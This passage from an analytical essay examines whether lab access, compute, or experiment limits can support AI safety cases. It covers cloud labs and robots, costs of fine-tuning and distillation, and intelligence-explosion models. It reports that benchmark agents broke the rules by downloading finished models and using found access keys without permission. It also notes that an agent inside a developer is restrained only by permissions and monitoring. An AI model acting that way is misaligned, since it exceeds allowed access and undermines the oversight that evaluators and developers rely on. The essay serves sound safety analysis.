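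OpenAI's figure of 36,000 mixtures covers the whole project. The six rounds of design took six months and account for 29,527 of those mixtures. Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws, though a checking program had already rejected designs that the laboratory could not run.

People still did a great deal of the work:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that controlled the robots. GPT-5 chose the mixtures within limits that people had set.
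- Staff prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines.
- When early results varied too much, staff changed some of the stock solutions and tested them by hand.
- The team bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved two of the main ingredients themselves.
- Staff retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes.

The headline cost comes from those tubes, which gave higher yields than the robots' plates. It is also unclear what caused the improvement. Results jumped in the fourth round, but by then the team had improved the ingredients and given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the best existing method, and nobody tested these changes separately.

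Smith and colleagues chose not to let GPT-5 write the robots' instructions because they wanted it to concentrate on the biology, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-5 could have written them. The result is also narrow, since one of the improved mixtures made only six of the twelve other proteins the team tried in amounts that a standard test could easily show. OpenAI acknowledged that the practical work still needs experienced operators.

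The staff and robots completed the laboratory step, so a developer could not cite the human work as proof that the bottleneck still holds. The human work matters because the staff could have refused to do it.

### Who can use a service laboratory?

In 2019, it seemed that almost anyone might soon be able to rent a cloud laboratory. *Laboratories in the cloud*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that customers of Transcriptic, a Californian company, gave their name, email address, organisation and payment details, then specified experiments through a web page. The company would not ship samples to or from home addresses. At a competitor, Emerald Cloud Laboratory, the average experiment cost $25. Most of Transcriptic's customers were large drug companies, but the company said it was working towards serving smaller ones.

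The cloud lab market has not developed as expected. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a forum post written shortly after the GPT-5 experiment, counts only three main commercial providers. Emerald's contracts reportedly start at more than $250,000 a year. Customers have to work with the provider's staff to translate an experiment into the provider's software, which is rarely worth the effort unless they want to run the experiment many times. Transcriptic's successor, Strateos, has been moving towards installing its software in clients' laboratories.

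The post replied to a podcast guest who claimed there were dozens of cloud laboratories, perhaps a hundred. A 2025 RAND report identified 15 organisations, but the post's author believes most of these run private systems that outsiders cannot use. Providers also ask about the procedure and its purpose, so the author expects a would-be attacker to face awkward conversations.

Sources disagree about how much providers know about their customers' work. The 2019 article warned that a cloud laboratory does not necessarily know which experiments its customers are running. The post describes a long set-up process in which staff could hardly avoid finding out. Both may have been right when written, because a provider with a few large customers can know each of them better than a provider with thousands of small ones. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) states that most cloud laboratories screen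 orders for malicious activity but some do not.

Governments have found these services hard to fit into existing rules. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes cloud laboratories as a challenge for export controls. Those controls mostly cover equipment, organisms and directly related information, but a cloud laboratory may send its customer only data. In 2019 the Australia Group, a forum of 43 mainly Western countries that coordinates such controls, was considering options ranging from voluntary industry screening to new export rules.

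Service laboratories are also poor at some kinds of work. Automation suits experiments that customers repeat thousands of times with small variations, like those GPT-5 designed. For one-off work, the post's author is more concerned about contract research organisations, where people carry out experiments for customers. Customers have to explain what they want, so these firms usually learn more about a project than an automated service would. And when an experiment fails, someone still has to understand the biology well enough to find out why.

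### Robots at the bench

The robots at Ginkgo worked in a space built for them, where a track carried standard plates from one instrument to the next. Red Queen Bio and a firm called Robot on Rails built a more flexible machine. It used a language model to turn a procedure written in plain English into movements, and a vision system to find the equipment.

The robot carried out the DNA procedure from the GPT-5 experiment, using both the standard version and one that GPT-5 had improved. The improved version was 2.39 times as effective as the standard one when people did the work, and 2.13 times as effective when the robot did. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many successful colonies of bacteria as people did. This may be good enough for comparing two methods, but not for work that depends on a high yield.

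Simple laboratory robots are fairly cheap. The forum post mentions liquid-handling machines that cost about $16,000, and an AI model can help write the software that controls them. But each machine does only a narrow range of tasks, and the owner still needs to know some biology and be able to deal with hardware faults.

General-purpose robots could eventually do a wider range of work, and Google DeepMind is among the companies developing AI models to control them.

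A robot's success at factory work would be weak evidence that it could do laboratory work. Factory parts are usually solid, and a misplaced one is easy to see. Laboratory workers handle living cells and tiny volumes of liquid, and contamination may not show until long after the mistake that caused it. Tests in simulation can omit these difficulties.

Laboratory procedures also have many steps. If a robot had a 95% chance of success at each of 20 actions in a row, it would complete all 20 only about 36% of the time. A robot that could notice a dropped tube and pick up another would do much better, but repeating the last action would not fix a contaminated culture.

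Access to robots is also controlled differently. A service laboratory can examine every order, but a robot's seller may deal with the buyer only once. After the sale, the remaining checks fall mostly to the companies that supply the robot's software and materials.

### From inability to access

A developer could accept all of this and still defend the laboratory bottleneck, because each substitute adds a delay, someone who can refuse, and a chance that someone will notice. GPT-5's work at Ginkgo took six months even with a willing partner. If a project needed help from ten outsiders, and each had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is about 65%.

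If providers turn away suspicious orders, that may be enough to show that an attack is unlikely. But it does not support an inability argument, which has to hold even without safeguards. A provider's screening is a safeguard, even though the AI developer does not run it.

The two claims need different evidence. Testing a model's biological knowledge cannot show whether a laboratory screens its customers. The developer would need evidence about each kind of gatekeeper, and would have to watch for changes unrelated to its model.

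| Substitute | Who can refuse | Evidence that would support the claim | What could weaken it with no change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled partner | The partner, and the institution that runs the laboratory | Records of how institutions supervise laboratory use and handle concerns | Less supervision, or more people with the skill |
| Hired worker | The worker and the marketplace | The share of authorised test listings that the marketplace stops | New marketplaces, or more skilled workers on them |
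| Service laboratory | The provider | The share of providers that screen customers and orders, and the results of authorised test orders | Cheaper contracts, simpler software or new providers |
| Robot | The seller, and suppliers of software and materials | Checks on sales, and tests of robots on harmless bench work | Lower prices or more capable robots |

An access claim is weakest for people who need little outside help. A biologist who already has a laboratory and lacks only a design has to get past few of these gatekeepers, and trials on novices also provide little evidence about such a person. For this user, the main remaining control may be the AI developer's safeguards on what the model will explain.

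The present limits on cloud laboratories are partly commercial. Providers charge a lot and work closely with each customer because their systems are hard to use, and the close contact also gives them a chance to ask questions. If better software made small customers profitable, a provider could lower its prices and work less closely with each customer, even if no AI model had learned any more biology.

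## Does the need for large-scale compute stop a model from building what it lacks?

A model that lacks an ability might get it by building something that has it. For example, an AI agent that translates Welsh badly could train a small translation model and use that. The compute version of a bottleneck argument says that this won't work for dangerous abilities because it costs too much:

1. The harm requires capability C, which the model lacks.
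2. The model can gain C only by training another model that has it.
3. That training needs more compute than the model's resource budget allows.
4. So C stays out of reach.

People who find line 3 obvious are usually thinking of the compute needed to train a leading model from scratch. But the argument depends on the compute needed for the least demanding way to get C, which may involve much less training or none.

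### From operations to dollars

A rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a standard language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active ones.

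Training a small model with 4 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²), or 9.6 × 10²² operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, one chip does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the run takes about 67,000 chip-hours. At the early-2026 rental price of $2.50 to $3 per chip-hour assumed in *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the run costs about $167,000 to $200,000.

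Leading models cost far more to train. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on about 60 tokens per parameter. By the rule, training such a model takes about 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 51 million chip-hours. That is about twelve weeks on 25,000 H100s, and would cost $130 million to $150 million at the same rental price.

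These figures leave out staff, data, failed runs and the experiments needed to find a good method. They are also based on rented H100s, whereas a large developer would probably use newer chips on long contracts.

### What the cheaper routes cost

The table compares four other routes with training the same model from scratch, at the same rental price.

| Route | Example | Compute | Cost | Same model from scratch |
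|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) | An agent trains a model of about 4 billion parameters for one task | Up to 10 chip-hours | Up to $30 | $167,000–200,000 |
| Learning from a stronger model's outputs | Researchers train a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked answers | 7 chip-hours | About $20 | $3.3–4 million |
| Using an existing tool | An agent runs a free chess program | No training | Close to zero | Does not apply |
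| More compute at run time | A 4-billion-parameter model makes 200 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long | A few chip-minutes | Under $1 | $167,000–200,000 |

The compute figures for the two training routes come from real experiments. The run-time figure is calculated from two operations per parameter for each token. The last column assumes 4 trillion training tokens for the smaller model and 10 trillion for the larger one.

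All of these routes are cheap partly because someone else has already paid for the expensive part. A developer paid for the original compute behind the open-weight model, and the agent only adds to it. The comparison shows that the cost of a capability depends on what already exists and who can use it, not that anyone can get any capability for $30.

### Agents that train other models

Rank and colleagues measured how well AI agents further train existing models. They gave each agent a small open-weight model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agent had to find its own data and write its own code. The study paired four models with seven tests, on subjects such as school mathematics, programming and health advice, for a total of 28 combinations.

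In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, better at writing short programs. Its first attempt used about 200,000 examples and timed out after nearly six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, repaired a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37%. Claude's model calls cost $4.62, on top of the chip rental.

*PostTrainBench* appeared in March 2026, and later agents have done much better on the same tests with the same hardware and time limit. The newer scores come from *TrainExplorer*, a November 2026 paper that also introduced an agent system of the same name.

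| What produced the small models' answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original models | 7.5% |
| The original models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Training by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Training by Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| Training by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| Training by TrainExplorer, using the model GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| The official versions, post-trained by their developers | 51.1% |

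The official versions are hard to beat, because developers can use thousands of chip-hours for post-training. But they have to be good at many things, while each agent worked towards a single test, and on some tests that was enough for an agent to do better. One agent got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling (writing correct commands for other software), while Google's own version scored 67%.

Some of the improvement may come from following instructions better rather than from greater underlying ability. The original models often failed because they didn't answer in the required format, and adding worked examples to the prompt more than doubled their average score without any training. Agents have made less progress on hard reasoning: on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, TrainExplorer's models averaged 11%, compared with 29% for the official versions. Ten hours of training seems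 to work best when the starting model already has most of what the task needs.

Better methods raised the scores without more chip time. GLM-5.2 averaged 31.7% in an ordinary coding agent and 39.0% in TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer first consults a library of more than 300 research papers and lists strategies that might suit the task. It then changes one part of the training process at a time to isolate the effect of each change. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* reported that agents tend to stick with one strategy. TrainExplorer did this less, switching strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the ordinary agent.

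Training can improve an agent's skill at training other models. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, collected 350 complete records of agents training models. They kept only runs that had closed more than half the gap between the original model and its official version. They then trained GLM-5.3 on these records, leaving out decisions that a reviewing model judged poor. GLM-5.3's score rose from 36.6% to 48.2% on a newer, six-test version of *PostTrainBench*, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. People designed this process, so it does not show that GLM-5.3 could have improved itself unaided.

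Not every model can do this work. *AutoTrainess* (2026), which tested another system for automated training, reports poor results from smaller agents such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. An agent may therefore need considerable ability before it can realistically gain more through cheap training.

The agents in these experiments could also score each attempt automatically, so they knew whether a change had worked. A harmful project might not have a quick and reliable test for the capability it wants, and without one an agent could spend its ten hours making the model worse without noticing.

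### Taking the ability from another model

Rank and colleagues found that some agents cheated. Some downloaded a finished model instead of training one, and some found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data from other models. The rules forbade swapping in a finished model because the researchers wanted to measure training skill. Outside a benchmark, an agent can easily get C by downloading a model that already has it, which makes line 2 of the argument false.

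If the stronger model isn't available to download, its answers can serve as training data. In a project called s1, published in January 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a mathematics contest before training and 15 afterward.

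The full project took more than those 26 minutes of training. The researchers chose the 1,000 problems from about 59,000 candidates, and other people had already trained the student and teacher models. The test was also small, with only 30 problems. But the gain was large for seven chip-hours, and it was in a kind of reasoning that people had associated with large amounts of training.

This route works only if a model with C already exists and its owner lets it answer the relevant questions. Nobody has a reason to refuse questions about mathematics, but the provider's safeguards may block the answers if the capability is dangerous. In that case, the claim that C is out of reach depends on those safeguards rather than on a shortage of compute.

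### Using a tool or more attempts

Some capabilities require no training. A language model that plays chess badly can run a chess program that beats every human player. The Connect Four program described earlier is a similar case.

Specialised scientific software may fill gaps in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites tests in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools, at least for initial tasks. The forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out that a general model can make existing capabilities easier to access without advancing biology. It recommends that developers assess models and tools together.

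A model can also use more compute while it works on a problem. The s1 researchers made their model continue reasoning when it was about to stop, and its contest score rose from 15 problems to 17 with no further training. Another method is to make many attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 tries.

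Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. This is easy when the answer is a program that either runs or doesn't, but hard when it is a design that takes months of laboratory work to check. More attempts also won't help if the model has no chance of success on a single attempt.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Even training from scratch takes less compute than many people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than larger training runs have. By the arithmetic above, 10²⁶ operations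 take about 69 million H100-hours and cost $175 million to $210 million.

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that developers slow down at common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan objected that pretraining loss doesn't capture what those later stages add. According to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his figures show that three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

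He also expected that if only pretraining were limited, developers would train smaller base models and compensate with more intensive reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

The 10²⁶ figure matters because laws use it. California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. California reviews its definitions every year, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026.

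A legal threshold like this determines who has to follow certain rules, and it can be useful for that even if it is imprecise. It becomes a bottleneck claim when someone argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous because its training used less compute than the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure refutes that argument for anything that Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can do.

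Lowering the threshold would cover more models but leave the same gap. Ten hours on one H100 is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 700,000 times less than 10²⁵. A rule could add the compute used to train the starting model, but the total would still omit tools, extra attempts and the compute behind any stronger model whose answers served as training data.

### When compute is still a barrier

The compute bottleneck argument is most convincing for a capability that no existing model has. Nobody can download that capability or learn it from another model's answers, so creating it may take a very large training run. A project would need about 29,000 H100s to finish 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and the chips alone would draw around 20 megawatts. Someone has to sell the chips, house them and supply the power, and any of these people might notice or refuse. The run would also cost about $175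 million, which a model working without its developer's knowledge could hardly spend unnoticed.

Kaplan's disclosure is also only about most models, and Nesov thinks it is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeding 10²⁶ operations. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ and that methods found since then make training about three times as efficient. A new developer with those methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. These figures are guesses, but they show how compute could still be a barrier to matching the largest models even if most models needed less.

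Finding the methods takes compute too. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments as well as final training runs. A project that can copy a published method can skip much of this experimentation.

backslashN worries that the disclosure weakens proposals for international agreements on AI. One such proposal, Plan A, would have made better algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous training needs fewer chips than its designers assumed, inspectors would have to watch many more places. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which neither of them knows.

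The need for a large cluster is also no barrier to someone who already controls one. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the research organisation Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the rental price used above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 2% of that. An AI agent working inside such a company is therefore close to enough compute to train a frontier model. Permissions and monitoring keep the agent from using it, so a safety case for that agent has to show that those controls work.

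If S is "someone carries out a new large training run", then P(not N), the chance that the step is unnecessary, is close to 1 when a model with C is free to download. It is much lower when no model has C and years of work on smaller models have produced nothing similar. Compute differs from laboratory work because a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, so once one developer releases it, nobody else has to repeat the training.

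### How to state an upper bound

A developer can't directly establish by experiment that no project with a certain budget could get C. If a team scores 23% on a test, that proves 23% is possible on its budget, but another team might do better. For example, in March 2026 the best agent on *PostTrainBench* scored 23.2% with ten hours on one chip. By November, the best score under the same limit was 39.0%.

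The developer can still make a useful claim if it says how hard people tried. With invented figures, such a claim might read:

> Six engineers and two leading AI agents spent ten weeks trying to reach 80% on test T, the level we think the harm requires. They could use any public model, tool or method, 10,000 H100-hours, and $50,000 of access to other companies' models. Their best score was 35%. We conclude that a project with a tenth of these resources is unlikely to reach 80% before June 2027. This conclusion will stop applying sooner if anyone releases a stronger open-weight model.

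The team in this example had ten times the resources that the claim covers. This margin allows for a method up to ten times as efficient, if the better method has the same effect as more compute. But a new tool or a stronger model to learn from can provide what no amount of extra training on the old data would, so the claim has to lapse when either appears.

The gap between 35% and 80% is a second margin, which allows for errors in the test and in the choice of 80%. The developer should report how the score changed as the team spent more. If the score levelled off early at 35%, extra compute probably wouldn't have helped much, but if it was still rising when the money ran out, the claim is much weaker. Test T should also measure a harmless ability that is about as hard to acquire as C, and the developer has to defend that comparison separately.

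This approach suits small budgets. A developer worried about a project with $100 million of compute can't spend $1 billion on a test, so it would have to extrapolate from smaller runs. It should then publish the range the data support as well as the central estimate, and say which of the cheaper routes the extrapolation leaves out.

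## Would a shortage of compute hold back AI research done by AI?

Some also argue that compute is a bottleneck on the pace of AI research as a whole. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. If they did all of it, better algorithms would let a company run more or smarter AI systems, which would find still better algorithms. Progress might then keep speeding up without any new chips. Researchers call this a software-only intelligence explosion.

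Sceptics object that nobody can tell which ideas will improve a model without training models to test them, and that takes compute. A company with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. Each discovery would also take more experiments than the last as the easy ones ran out, so progress would eventually slow. In this argument, H is the explosion and S is a large increase in the compute available for experiments.

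Whether the explosion needs S depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Researchers with more time to think might design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early, or learn from a small model what others learn from a large one.

### The production function

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), a number saying how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, to AI research:

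F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

- F is the effective amount of research effort.
- K is research compute, the compute a company uses for experiments.
- L is cognitive labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and 1 − γ is the weight on labour.

At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so F takes its limiting value, K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

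Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5) and both inputs start at 1, so F is also 1. Labour then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If σ is 1, F is the square root of 100, or 10. If σ is 2, then r is 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

| Elasticity σ | F when labour is 10 | F when labour is 100 | F when labour is 10,000 | F when labour is unlimited |
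|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

Compute is a hard bottleneck when σ is below 1. F then has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise while compute stays fixed. But the ceiling can be high. If it allowed research to go 32 times as fast as today, ten years of work at the present pace would take under four months. Showing that σ is below 1 establishes that a limit exists, but one must still show that the limit is low enough to matter.

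### When would progress explode?

Whitfill and Wu put F into a second equation, for the rate at which algorithms improve:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. φ (phi) determines whether proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve (φ above 1) or harder (φ below 1). λ (lambda) is at most 1 and is lower when people or AI systems working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work.

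They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the chips are fixed. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises L. Growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, F approaches its ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if new improvements get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a human research staff of constant size could set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, extra labour is always useful, and the condition for accelerating progress is much easier to meet.

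For example, with the invented values φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the sum for σ equal to 1 is 0.9, which is too low, while the sum for σ above 1 is 1.3, which is enough. The condition for σ below 1 also fails, since φ is only 0.5. With these values, then, the outcome depends only on the elasticity σ. These conditions apply to the long run, though. If σ were only slightly below 1, progress could speed up a great deal before the ceiling had much effect.

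### Why the same data give opposite answers

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ, which measures how easily compute can replace labour, from what companies bought. If σ is high, a company should shift heavily towards compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. A σ of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by about 2%. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

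The estimated σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. In another version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. This is research compute divided by the compute used to train those models, with an allowance for learning from smaller experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

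An invented example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose compute gets ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a company's training runs and its research compute both grow 1,000-fold and its staff grows 2.5-fold. Compute per employee has risen 400-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, which implies a σ of about 2.6. But a full-size experiment now takes 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. Experiments per employee have fallen only 2.5-fold, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

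The disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. They have somewhat better data for the first, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

The data are also weak. The figures for research compute rest on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, in effect assuming that the number of possible full-size experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites, and they had to guess which chips some companies were using.

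The first estimate also depends on the method. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, and to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used only data from 2020 onwards. They describe such results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, and neither figure is clearly different from it. The second version was steadier, with every estimate in their checks at 0.13 or below. This steadiness is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to help explain research compute.

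### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Tom Davidson gave the opposing arguments in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was replying partly to Epoch AI, which had cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, unlimited AI researchers could make it only five or six times as fast. Economists' estimates for other settings run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which by the same formula puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

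Davidson thinks we can learn little about AI research from these figures. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply AI labour by many powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. This is weak evidence because it rests on eight guesses, but it concerns AI research directly, unlike estimates based on factories.

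Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that businesses need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. A sceptic can reply that finding a better way to do research may require experiments, and that thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run.

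He next argues that compute matters only for the experiments it makes possible. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supposedly fixed input grows. The sceptic answers that only experiments close to the size of the leading models matter. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of such experiments, because they improve research compute and training compute in the same proportion.

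Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He also notes that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, because extra researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments if σ were that low. It is much weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for a modest fall in the number of experiments.

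The formula is also symmetrical, so if a low σ applies to raw compute, a shortage of staff limits output just as a shortage of compute does. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited compute could only double the output of a fixed staff. Compute per employee has grown enormously since 2014, so extra compute should be nearly useless by now, yet companies keep paying for more. The near-frontier version avoids this problem because a company with larger models needs more compute to run the same number of experiments.

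Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers would be limited to speeding up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat doubts any limit below thirtyfold, because they could do so much to optimise software and design better experiments. He formed this judgement partly by talking to AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply defend a low ceiling.

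Finally, he argues that an explosion needs only one route on which compute is not a bottleneck. That route might be small experiments, better software around existing models, or training data that the models produce themselves. These are branches of an OR node, but they could all fail together if each eventually needs a full-scale test.

Davidson concludes that σ for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, and that compute would probably not prevent an explosion in its early stages. The table above partly supports him. With ten times the labour, the formula gives 2.8 if σ is 5/6 and 3.2 if σ is 1, a small difference. But the difference is larger with 1,000 times the labour, which he still counts as early, where the formula gives about 10 and 32.

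He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, though he calls these figures very tentative. By an explosion he means that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, rises at least 100,000-fold within a year with no new hardware.

### Tasks that only people can do

Davidson's ceilings assume unlimited AI labour that can do any research task. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops both assumptions. In his model, AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so fast work on some cannot fully make up for slow work on others. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed

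L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where L is now the number of human researchers and σ is the elasticity between tasks. At his baseline σ of 0.61, a company whose AI can do half of the tasks could reach at most about 6 times the output of its human staff. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370 times.

The other limit in the model is that AI systems doing research also need chips to run. If the number of chips is fixed, the supply of AI labour grows only when AI does more work per unit of compute, which Tadepalli calls efficiency. Without such gains, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour across them.

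An explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to at least double both efficiency and the human-task ceiling.

Tadepalli used recent trends to estimate how much each doubling of research raises AI's efficiency and its ceiling. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff about 2.4-fold. On those figures, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the requirement. For the ceiling, he used METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, which have doubled in length about every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of that growth to better software and combined this with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. By this estimate, each doubling of research raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

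So on his central estimates, tasks that only people can do are a looser limit than efficiency. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, efficiency was the tighter limit 80% of the time, and both conditions for an explosion held 49% of the time. He stresses that the 49% cannot be read as the probability of an explosion.

The result for human tasks depends on the strong assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Judging which research direction is worth pursuing, for example, may be hard for AI for reasons unrelated to length, and METR's 96 timed tasks may not represent it well. On the other hand, the model excludes full automation, so it does not apply to a company whose AI does everything.

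The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It therefore cannot be used to answer the sceptics' original objection. If experiments are a further requirement, including them would lower the 49% or leave it unchanged.

### Is research speeding up?

Observations from inside two leading companies suggest different answers. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

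METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

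Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the finding already crosses a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, and writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes that research won't run into a low ceiling, and sceptics about compute dispute that assumption.

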